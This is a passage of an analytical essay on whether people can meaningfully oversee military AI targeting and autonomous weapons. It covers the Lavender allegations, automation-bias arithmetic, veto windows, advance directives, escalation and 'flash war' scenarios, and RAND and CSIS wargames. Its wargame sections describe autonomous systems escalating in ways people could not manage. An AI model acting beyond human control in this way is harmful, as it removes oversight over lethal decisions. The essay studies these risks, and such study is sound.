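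The Israeli military rejects this account. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, it says that trained people make the targeting decisions. That doesn't rule out cursory checks, since a trained person could formally make every decision and still spend only 20 seconds on each.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This explanation changes who is responsible more than how much danger civilians faced. If commanders knew about a 10% error rate and ordered their staff to proceed, the staff were following a policy, and the psychology of individual operators is mostly irrelevant.

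The military also used software to judge the harm to bystanders. According to a report carried by the NZ Herald, it estimated how many civilians were in an area by combining drone footage with smartphone signals. The same report cites the Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, which collects soldiers' testimonies, as saying that the limit was about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member. A former military legal adviser said that the ratio in 2014 had been one civilian for a high-level militant. The military says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict. An officer could check every number and still approve a strike that an army with a lower limit would refuse.

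Ben Daniel (2026) continues the allegations in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Records of how long operators spent on each target, what information they opened and how often they rejected a recommendation would be much better evidence than anonymous testimony or official denials.

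Shereshevsky is more worried about what happens if the checking works. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could find only a limited number. A traditional process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. A reviewer who asks only whether each target is lawful will approve a level of destruction that was previously out of reach. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest presuming AI-assisted strikes unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowing them only against high-value targets. He admits that he has no empirical evidence that finding more targets leads to more destruction, and that armies that used AI might have pursued widespread destruction without it.

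### Are people good enough to be the check?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and reliably acts on good judgement. Decades of psychological research show that real people fall far short of this, especially in danger. Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law of armed conflict better than human soldiers ever have. He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which moves the emphasis from controlling attacks to approving the weapon.

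Soldiers also make terrible mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the enemy was approaching. He authorised fire that wounded two Rangers. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in close combat, where he thinks machines cannot judge context. But he thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have prevented his mistake.

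Heller is right that a human decision is not automatically a good one, but a person can usefully check a machine even if the machine alone does better on average than the person alone. Anyone who saw the turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle would catch the mistake, and Amoroso and colleagues argue that people can act as a fail-safe against errors of this kind.

Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A human checker judges each one correctly only 80% of the time, which is worse than the machine's 90%, but the checker's errors are unrelated to the machine's. The checker approves 20 of the 100 wrong targets and 720 of the 900 right ones, so only 2.7% of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 10% of the machine's recommendations. But the checker also rejects 180 legitimate targets, which a commander under attack might consider too many.

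Now suppose the same checker accepts the machine's answer without checking it in nine cases out of ten. The checker then rejects only 8 of the 100 wrong targets, and 9.4% of the approved targets are wrong, so deferring to the machine has removed nearly all the benefit of a second opinion.

The psychology Heller describes is therefore a problem for both sides. Fear and fatigue may make people poor soldiers, but they may also make them bad at checking a machine's recommendations. Critics of autonomous weapons can't assume that adding an operator solves the problem, and supporters of human oversight need to show that the operator's judgement remains independent in practice.

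### What improves checking

The most direct way to protect that independence is to have people judge the evidence before they see the recommendation. An analyst could look at unlabelled footage of the farmhouse, write down "truck, probably civilian", and only then see "launcher, 84%". The disagreement would be a reason to look again. Mitchell and colleagues' point about the order of decisions supports this, but the aircraft experiments can't show how much it helps, because everyone in them answered before seeing the recommendation. Judging first also takes time, and would give up part of the advantage of letting software search the footage.

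Showing people more information has mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept the system's recommendations and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Greater acceptance is an improvement if the recommendations are good. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs make people engage critically and verify the answer independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which displaying the AI's confidence improved people's sense of when to trust it, but not their performance.

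The evidence from military participants supports training most, but only indirectly. The West Point cadets did better than the public, but nobody has shown that their training was the cause. A stronger test would randomly assign similar officers to take a course on the system's failures or not, then compare how many wrong recommendations each group caught several months later. The course would have to cover good advice too, since cadets in the aircraft test may have resisted bad advice partly because they rarely changed their answers.

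Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers before they tire, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and adding pauses at important decisions. Amoroso and colleagues also want interfaces that slow people down when the stakes are high. These proposals are reasonable, but neither paper tests them in a targeting cell. More simply, commanders could stop rewarding staff for the number of targets they approve, which would at least remove a reason not to check.

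Some checks don't depend on the operator. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, and that precautions outside the operator's role are sometimes legally necessary. For example, a team could check the age of the records before the operator sees any target.

Commanders could also plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the operators catch. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. People have been found to become less careful with consistently accurate automation, so occasional planted errors might keep them alert, though this is an inference and not a result from military targeting. Another team would have to make sure it removed every planted target before a weapon was released.

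Planted errors can measure how well operators check, even if they don't improve checking. An operator who catches 15 out of 20 has a catch rate of 75%, although with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the system makes. If Lavender's operators had been tested with women's names planted in the list, an operator who checked only whether each person was male would have scored perfectly.

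## Whether oversight can work at machine speed

A weapon works at machine speed when it detects, decides and attacks faster than a person can follow case by case. Its operator may have only seconds to check a recommendation. The length of the veto window, the time in which someone can still stop the attack, therefore limits what any operator can do.

### The arithmetic of the veto window

Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 20 seconds before impact. The ship's defensive system needs 4 seconds to classify the missile, and an interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach it, so the interceptor must launch within 12 seconds of detection. The operator has nothing to judge until the missile is classified, which leaves 8 seconds to veto the launch. If five missiles arrive together and one operator considers them in turn, each gets 1.6 seconds.

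These numbers are only illustrative. The window is T − c − f, where T is the warning time, c the time needed to classify the threat and f the interceptor's flight time. One operator facing n threats has (T − c − f)/n for each. In 1.6 seconds a trained person can perhaps read a label and press a button, but can't look for evidence that the label is wrong. Five operators could each take one missile and have the full 8 seconds, but adding more staff wouldn't give any of them longer than that.

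Using the whole window also puts the ship at greater risk. If the system fires as soon as it has classified the missile, it can detect after 12 seconds whether the first interceptor hit, and still has the 8 seconds it needs to send another. If each interceptor independently has an 80% chance of hitting, two shots stop the missile 96% of the time. If an operator takes the full 8 seconds to think, the ship has time for only one shot, and its chance of being hit rises from 4% to 20%. Designers therefore have a good reason to make the veto window shorter than it has to be.

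American crews have had similar amounts of time to decide in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in late 2023. Admiral Cooper, then deputy commander of US forces in the region, told *60 Minutes* that a destroyer captain had "9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile flying at about 3,000 miles an hour. The captain of the USS Mason said his ship could detect such missiles when they were one to two minutes away, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. By February 2024, the Mason and three other ships had shot down more than a dozen ballistic missiles.

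So people can sometimes decide in seconds, which is easier when the question is narrow. According to Task & Purpose, the crew of another destroyer, the USS Carney, first had to ask "Is it inbound?" An object heading for the ship several times faster than an airliner is unlikely to be harmless. A slow drone or cruise missile is harder to judge because ordinary aircraft fly at similar speeds.

The crews sometimes had earlier warning. The admiral commanding the carrier group told *60 Minutes* that his ships would come under attack 5 or 10 minutes after detecting a Houthi surveillance drone. In those minutes a captain can find out which friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby and decide which automatic modes to allow. Human judgement may be more useful then than in the last 9 seconds.

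### Getting back into the loop

The 8-second window is based on an operator who already knows what is going on. Someone who has been watching a system run by itself may not, and would then need time to identify the objects on the screen before judging any of them.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people perform when automation fails. People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then the system failed. Poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness most likely came from the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it, and its size depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

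Automation doesn't always make people less aware of the situation, and much depends on which part of the work they keep. In a later study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided a control task between person and computer in several ways. People recovered worse from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. But they were more aware of the situation when the computer chose among the options, perhaps because this left them more attention for everything else.

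Neither experiment involved weapons, so neither gives a recovery time for a missile-defence crew. If recovery takes 5 seconds, the operator has 3 seconds left to judge one missile, or 0.6 seconds each for five.

Very slow systems cause a similar problem. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt points out that operators' attention wanes when a machine does almost nothing for hours, as an underwater drone may on a long patrol. She suggests that such systems should send short summaries and highlight changes, so that no one has to watch every minute.

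An operator who regains awareness in time may still hesitate. Jensen and Sharp argue in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* that people will doubt their own judgement when it differs from that of a system chosen for its speed and accuracy. They want armies to give commanders a built-in way to take back control and encourage them to use it. They would also penalise people who intervene wrongly without justification. The penalty is fair in principle, but it gives an operator with 8 seconds to act another reason not to intervene.

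Schwarz (2018) is more pessimistic in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an article on the ICRC's blog. She argues that the faster and more autonomous a system is, the less likely its users are to deliberate at all. She is probably right about the last seconds of a missile attack, but many decisions about targets do not have to be made that quickly.

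### Two kinds of time shortage

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when events set the deadline, as in their example of a nuclear warning, or in missile defence. It is induced when superiors press people to keep up with the machine's output, as reportedly happened to the Israeli targeting staff who worked with Lavender.

A simple way to tell these cases apart is by the effect of a ten-minute delay. If a missile is approaching a ship, the delay could result in the loss of the ship. If the target is a bunker that has stood in the same place for 20 years, the delay usually only reduces the number of targets struck that day. A mobile rocket launcher falls between the two because it may drive away or fire during the delay.

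Commanders can relieve induced scarcity by adding reviewers, approving fewer targets or no longer rewarding speed. These measures don't help much with inherent scarcity, where the main options are earlier warning and decisions made in advance.

Faster software doesn't always give people more time, because somebody has to check its results. If a program saves 6 minutes of analysis but its results take 7 minutes to check, the operator loses a minute. Amoroso and colleagues make this point about nuclear warning, where even a rare mistake would be catastrophic, but it applies to any decision that needs careful checking.

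The distinction is less clear when both sides are speeding up. A commander whose enemy can find and strike a headquarters in five minutes has a real five-minute deadline, even though the two armies created it by competing to be faster. The commander can't remove that deadline by giving the staff a more relaxed schedule.

### A thousand targets in a day

The 2026 Iran campaign shows how quickly review time can shrink when the number of targets rises. According to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Cooper described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the United States and Israel hit more targets per day at the start than in any of their other recent campaigns. Israel appears to have hit about half as many in the first days of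 its 2023 bombardment of Gaza.

The pace then fell. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, and CENTCOM's April 6 fact sheet gives a total of more than 13,000. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026).

If each reviewer works 12 hours a day and one person reviews each target, twenty reviewers have 14,400 minutes a day between them, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Five reviewers have 3.6 minutes per target.

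| Period | Targets per day, on average | Minutes per target with 20 reviewers | Minutes per target with 5 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| First 13 days | about 460 | about 31 | about 8 |
| February 28 to April 6 | about 340 | about 42 | about 11 |

The staffing levels in this table are assumed and are not evidence of how CENTCOM organised its reviews. Increasing the number of reviewers from five to 20 adds as much time per target as cutting the number of targets by three-quarters. The real times could be shorter than those in the table because reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. Requiring two people to examine each target would halve the time available for each.

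They could also be much longer, because work on many targets began well before the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on March 2 that the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning, and that US forces had struck "hundreds of pre-planned targets". According to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), about nine and a half hours passed between President Trump's final order and the start of the operation. So people did not necessarily have to judge each target from scratch in 14 minutes.

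For a target planned in advance, the main task on the day is to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Fourteen minutes may be plenty if the file already has a recent, dated image, but three or four probably aren't enough if the reviewer has to ask another unit for one. Long preparation doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the out-of-date entry for the school at Minab showed. The later weeks may better show how well people can review targets under pressure, since more of the targets then were presumably found during the fighting.

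Checking each target for longer would not have required many people. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 42 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift. That is a small number for a force with two aircraft carriers and hundreds of fighters in the region, although trained reviewers are harder to find than other staff. When software searches for targets, it saves labour, which lets commanders strike more targets, employ fewer people or check each target more carefully.

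Some of the pressure for speed came from the troops, at least according to their superiors. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth said after a visit in March that he had heard, "We want everything faster." Klare reports that human officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike. An officer who shares the enthusiasm for speed may not notice that the reviews are getting shorter.

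### The military case for speed

Delay can kill people too. If the truck beside the farmhouse really is a launcher, each minute of review gives it time to fire at a town or drive away and fire from somewhere else. The soldiers and civilians it would hit have as strong a claim to protection as the people in the farmhouse, and a slow, careful review doesn't protect them if the launcher escapes.

Speed also makes surprise possible. Caine described the opening of the Iran campaign as a single wave of more than 100 aircraft, timed to follow an Israeli action. Its targets included missile sites, command posts and ships. If the United States had spread the first day's 1,000 strikes over two weeks, Iran could have moved many of its launchers and used them against American bases. A commander might therefore have a sound reason to strike even a fixed target on the first day. The ten-minute test doesn't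 capture this, because one team that spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets needs a week to get through them.

Perhaps the best argument is that speed can give people more time to judge. Suppose a launcher will stay where it is for an hour. If staff need 50 minutes to find it and collect the intelligence, the officer has 10 minutes to decide. If software does that work in 2 minutes, the officer has 58. Cooper has said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, but that doesn't require the human decision to be faster too.

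Fast planning can also keep information current. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the US military's standard cycle for planning air missions takes 72 hours. A strike may therefore depend on facts that are three days old. Shortening the cycle would make aircraft more responsive and could reduce the chance that a family moves into a building after planners have judged it empty.

Militaries also feel pressure to act faster than their enemies. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, calls this a "have, have-not world" and argues that a force able to go from detection to strike in seconds makes its adversary obsolete, according to Al-Monitor. Palantir sells such systems, but the idea is old. The American air force colonel John Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and militaries have long tried to complete it faster than their opponents. Jensen and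 Sharp expect states to take people out of the loop altogether if their survival depends on it.

This argument strongly supports fast defences, searching and planning, but it gives less support to short human reviews, especially when the target is a building, which can't move. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that as AI tools become normal, armed forces may give up human consideration for speed without much thought.

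Even if accuracy stays the same, approving more targets produces more errors. A process that is wrong 2% of the time produces one bad target a day if it approves 50 targets daily, and 20 if it approves 1,000. To keep the number at one, the error rate would have to fall to 0.1%. In Angelo (2026), *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, also argues that AI multiplies the degree of error itself. That claim is harder to establish, and the concern about volume doesn't depend on it.

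### Deciding before launch

If the veto window is too short for judgement, people could judge earlier. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can supervise it after launch. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control depends on competent people controlling the policy loop.

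Commanders can limit what a weapon does partly through the hardware. A drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. Commanders can also restrict the area where the weapon operates, set it to switch itself off after an hour, and choose what its sensors must detect before it attacks.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also require several sensors to agree, and add a camera where tanks and bulldozers are likely to be mixed. On soft ground, where a tank may cause little vibration, it can make sense to turn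 off the vibration sensor.

Wood thinks such a weapon may involve more human judgement than decision support does. Before launching it, the commander has to think through the targets, the bystanders and the possible mistakes. Someone with a list of recommendations can rely on the software instead and still be formally in the loop. However, Wood is comparing a careful commander with a careless analyst. He assumes that commanders are competent and act in good faith, but a hurried one could copy yesterday's settings without looking at the map.

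His idea of control also requires fairly little. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has control of the weapon but is using it negligently. On his account, as on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, control doesn't make a strike legitimate.

Devitt proposes a procedure that would make careless settings harder to approve. Her "advance control directive" is modelled on the documents patients use to say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before a mission, the commander would work with lawyers, engineers and other experts to write down what the weapon can do, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the legal limits and who is responsible for what. The weapon would keep records for later review.

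The group would first rehearse the mission in simulation. They would slow down a fast system, such as a defence against cyberattack, so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one to keep them alert. The crew of the ship facing five missiles could spend an hour on a 20-second attack, changing the mix of friendly and civilian aircraft to see when the system made mistakes. They would then know in advance when to forbid automatic fire.

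Devitt also gives the main reason for caution, which is the large body of evidence that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and it is hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. She thinks weapons may be easier in one respect, since people can limit what a machine does and it has no wishes that could change. But this is also a weakness, because a weapon may carry out its instructions in an unexpected situation where a doctor could see that a patient's instructions didn't fit.

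### When circumstances change after launch

Wood accepts that circumstances can change after a weapon's release, even while a bullet is in the air. He argues that this is true of all weapons, and that people control their actions but never the full outcome. He compares an autonomous weapon to a grenade that a soldier throws into a building the enemy is firing from. Civilians might be inside, but in Wood's view the soldier still controls the grenade.

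A grenade lands within seconds, so the soldier's information has little time to go out of date. When a weapon searches for two hours, civilians have far more time to enter the area.

A rough model suggests why a time limit that works well at sea may do little in a city. If civilians enter an area independently, with an average of m minutes between arrivals, the chance that at least one arrives while a weapon is active for t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/m). If a civilian vessel enters a patch of open sea once every 100 hours on average, the chance that one arrives during a two-hour mission is about 2%. On a city block that someone enters every two minutes on average, the chance is about 92% in five minutes and 22% in 30 seconds. These rates are invented, and real arrivals are often not independent because people move in groups, especially when they are fleeing.

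Wood and Devitt therefore have the stronger case on the open sea, where there are few civilians and a warship is usually easier to recognise than a fighter in a crowd. Even there, the crew of a damaged ship may surrender after the weapon has been launched. The case is weaker in busy waters such as the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, which is only 20 miles wide and lies on a route that carries about 15% of world trade.

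In a city, the objection is usually decisive against a weapon that searches for vehicles or people without live supervision. Limiting the types of target helps less there because fighters may use ordinary cars, and the same car may carry a family an hour later. Live supervision isn't enough by itself, but an operator with a clear picture and enough time can see the family arrive. The objection is weaker against a system that only shoots down incoming rockets, because rockets look very different from anything civilians use, although falling debris can still hurt people.

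As a partial remedy, Devitt proposes that the weapon compare its sensor data with the information in the directive. It could then abandon the attack if, for example, it found far more vehicles than the commander expected. This works only for changes that the weapon's sensors can detect. An anti-tank weapon that detects targets by engine noise would not detect that a family has moved into the farmhouse.

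Many cases fall between the sea and the city, and small details can decide them. A commander who sends Wood's anti-tank weapon over empty fields for 20 minutes at night can reasonably defend that decision. If the commander uses the same settings during the harvest, when farmers may work past midnight, the weapon could destroy a combine harvester and kill its driver.

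## What a person must know to judge escalation

A commander can choose the place and time of a strike to protect civilians and still misjudge how the enemy's government will respond. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as a widening or intensifying of conflict that crosses a threshold, meaning a line that at least one side considers significant. Because a threshold may exist only in the minds of the adversary's leaders, a commander cannot rely on studying the target to find it.

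### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when leaders know that an act will cross a threshold and choose it anyway, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

Accidental escalation starts with an unintended act. On August 24, 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

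Inadvertent escalation is harder to see coming, because people do what they intended but misjudge what it means to the adversary. In late 1950, United Nations forces pushed the North Korean army out of South Korea and continued into the North. American officials considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the possibility. China then sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years. Historians long assumed that the advance towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked China. More recent work with Chinese records suggests that the provocation was crossing the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas, far to the south. China had tried to warn the United States, but too subtly, and didn't realise that the Americans had failed to understand.

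These kinds of escalation need different responses. Leaders can deter deliberate escalation by convincing the other side that it would suffer for escalating or gain nothing. Threats don't help with inadvertent escalation, because the other side doesn't realize it is escalating, so RAND recommends making thresholds clearer. Training, reliable equipment and clear rules of engagement make accidental escalation less likely. A single crisis can involve more than one kind, as when Britain deliberately bombed Berlin after Germany bombed London by accident.

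### Four things the operator rarely knows

An operator could correctly answer the five questions suggested earlier for judging an attack and still be unable to judge what the adversary will do next. That requires four other pieces of information.

| What someone needs to know | Who is most likely to know | What the operator usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Which acts the adversary would treat as a serious escalation | The adversary's leaders, then one's own intelligence analysts and diplomats | A list of forbidden targets, often without reasons |
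| Whether the adversary's last move was an order or an automatic response | The adversary's commanders and engineers | A view of the move itself |
| What the rest of one's own force is doing | A fleet or regional headquarters | A view of one area |
| How governments and the public will interpret the act | Political leaders, diplomats and regional specialists | Very little |

The adversary's thresholds are sometimes unknown. Its leaders may not have decided how they would respond, or may keep a threshold secret to avoid revealing a weakness.

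Whether a person ordered the last move matters because an order is evidence of what the other government wants. If software fired at a false alarm, that government may be as surprised as anyone. But an observer can't easily tell an ordered move from an automatic one. Altmann and Sauer point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that the difference may be a single checkbox in the software. Learning that the move was automatic might not calm anyone. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national security experts are more forgiving of a human error, such as shooting down an aircraft by accident, than of an error by an AI-directed system. They may want to punish the rival for letting a machine make the decision.

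Even heads of government can be unaware of their own side's plans. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, wanted to keep Britain out of the war, but his army's mobilisation plan required sending troops into Belgium, which Britain had promised by treaty to defend. According to RAND, only the German army could have explained this to him. An operator today might likewise destroy a radar without knowing that bombers from the same side are about to take off on an exercise. Each act might look minor, but together they could look like the start of an invasion.

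Some of this ignorance is unavoidable. Intelligence about an adversary's thresholds is usually secret, and an operator with a few minutes to judge a target has no time to study foreign policy. A government also wouldn't want every operator to act on a personal theory of what the enemy will tolerate. But RAND also blames military habit and excessive concern for secrecy when people at the front don't understand what their commanders are trying to avoid. An operator can at least learn which decisions to pass to someone better informed.

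### Two fleets in a strait

Some commanders already plan to fill narrow seas with uncrewed vessels and aircraft. According to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, has said he wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". He said this would give him a month to prepare.

In a simpler, imaginary strait, two countries called East and West are in a dispute but not at war. Both patrol with uncrewed, automated boats. Their rules allow a boat to fire warning shots at a vessel about to ram it, return fire, defend another boat nearby, and destroy whatever is guiding weapons towards it. Suppose the law permits all of this in self-defence. West's cabinet has privately decided to treat an attack on its coastal radar as the start of an invasion, because the radar is its main means of detecting one, and nobody in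 East's government knows about this decision.

1. At 0 seconds, the steering jams on a West boat, which swings towards an East boat.
2. At 4 seconds, the East boat fires warning shots.
3. At 7 seconds, the West boat's software classifies the shots as an attack, and the boat returns fire and disables the East boat.
4. At 15 seconds, two more East boats sink the West boat.
5. At 30 seconds, other West boats launch missiles at those two, using the coastal radar to guide them.
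6. At 50 seconds, East boats destroy the radar, which stands on an empty headland.

Nobody has died, and every shot has a reasonable justification. But when West's cabinet learns that its invasion radar is gone, it orders air strikes on East's ports. The steering fault was an accident, and the attack on the radar was inadvertent escalation. The air strikes are deliberate, but neither government chose the escalation that led to them.

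With humans in the loop, and a minute to approve or refuse each of the five decisions to fire, the sequence takes about five minutes instead of 50 seconds. The operator who controls the warning shots might notice that the West boat isn't responding to its rudder, hold fire and try the radio, which could end the incident. But if the operator approves the shots, the operators who follow have easy decisions. Each sees a military vessel that has just fired on a friendly one, with no civilians nearby. The last operator confirms that the radar is military, that it is guiding missiles and that the headland is empty, and approves the strike. West still bombs the ports, even though all five operators judged their targets carefully.

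The extra minutes help only if someone with wider knowledge can use them. An officer at East's headquarters who suspected what the radar meant to West could prevent the war by forbidding the last shot.

With humans on the loop, East's operator has 20 seconds between the missile launch and the strike on the radar. The operator can press a veto button in that time, but can't find out why a veto would matter. A veto is also risky because it stops only East's boats. If East's boats cease fire after 20 seconds, West's boats will keep shooting at them. Each operator therefore has a reason to wait for the other side to stop first.

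If the operators are confused and do nothing, the shooting stops when humans are in the loop but continues when they are on the loop. This is a strong argument for requiring approval when the boats are uncrewed, since a navy can accept losing a few while people work out what is happening.

### Flash wars and the flash crash

Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist, argue that autonomous weapons could start a war too fast for anyone to stop it. In their scenario, two adversaries place swarms of these weapons close together during a crisis. A swarm that waits for human approval may not survive an attack, so both sides program theirs to respond in a split second. Neither can test beforehand how its software will interact with the enemy's. Then a sensor misidentifies a glint of sunlight as the flame of a rocket, and the swarms' reactions to each other turn the crisis into a war.

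Rules that look moderate can cause escalation. Suppose that each side's software responds with r times the force it has just detected. After n responses, the force is rⁿ times its starting level. If r is 1.2, ten responses multiply the force by about six, which takes less than a minute if each response takes five seconds. If r is 0.9, ten responses reduce it to about a third of its starting level. An engineer who examined only one side's program might see the extra 20% as a sensible margin of safety.

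Altmann and Sauer mention a harmless example from 2011. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set prices automatically, and the programs reacted to each other's prices until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* says the crash began with a large sale of futures contracts, which are agreements to trade at a set price later. High-speed trading programs worsened the fall by passing the contracts rapidly back and forth, and the market lost about $1 trillion in value. It was reasonable for each trader to sell, but the combined effect was disastrous for the market.

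Defense One (2015) concluded from the crash that a person in the loop could act as a "human circuit breaker". The crash only partly supports this, because human investors also sold their shares and deepened the fall. People who see only the same alarming numbers as the machines may react the same way.

Market regulators can also halt trading. After the crash, American regulators, who already had circuit breakers for the whole market, added ones that halt trading in a single stock when its price moves too quickly. Paul Scharre, who has written on autonomous weapons, noted in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such safeguards. A stock exchange can stop all traders at once, so none of them loses by stopping first, but no authority can do this for two navies. Deaths are also irreversible, whereas a market can recover its losses.

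In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. A patrol boat carries a few missiles, and its targets have to be within range. The fight in the strait would end within minutes as the boats sank or ran out of ammunition, unless people sent more. West's cabinet turned it into a war by ordering the air strikes. Machines on their own are most likely to produce a flash battle, and the greater danger is how frightened leaders respond. Altmann and Sauer also accept that their mechanism doesn't apply when only one side has autonomous weapons.

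Machine speed could also make it harder to stop a war. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys names one such difficulty after the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators signed a peace treaty. An automated boat that has lost contact with its headquarters could likewise attack after a ceasefire, and the other side might think the ceasefire was a trick.

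### RAND's wargame

There has never been a flash war, so much of the evidence comes from wargames. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes one set in a future in which China was the strongest power in East Asia. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether faster decisions would also make a crisis escalate faster.

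In an account of the moves published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings, and China simply watched.

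The misunderstanding began when China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players were bewildered and saw no point to it. After the blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with people on board, causing the first deaths of the game.

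China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleet, which withdrew after suffering damage and casualties. The game ended there. China declared victory, and the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

RAND concluded from a wargame that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, the project's leader, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

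RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and most of the forces at risk were machines. Japan and the United States operated roughly this way, while China relied on machines for decisions and had crews exposed to attack. The drawback of the safer arrangement was that Japan and the United States mostly reacted, while China determined when the conflict escalated.

In the published moves, an AI recommended the puzzling blockade, but Japan and the United States had time to think and decided for themselves to sink a crewed submarine. The game is therefore better evidence that people struggle to interpret a machine's moves than that machines will start a "flash war" in seconds.

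The game is also limited evidence because it was a single game, and its course depended on who was playing. It involved future systems, so their behaviour reflected what the designers and players imagined. There was no matching game without AI, which matters because human players escalate too. In a 2004 US Air Force wargame, escalation ran out of control and surprised both the players and the people running it. That game and others like it led the Air Force to commission *Dangerous Thresholds*.

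### Later games

A game CSIS ran in early 2023 was better designed for comparing groups. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the leaders of a fictional country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while for the other those capabilities were unknown. Everything else was the same, and CSIS had scripted the rival's moves in advance.

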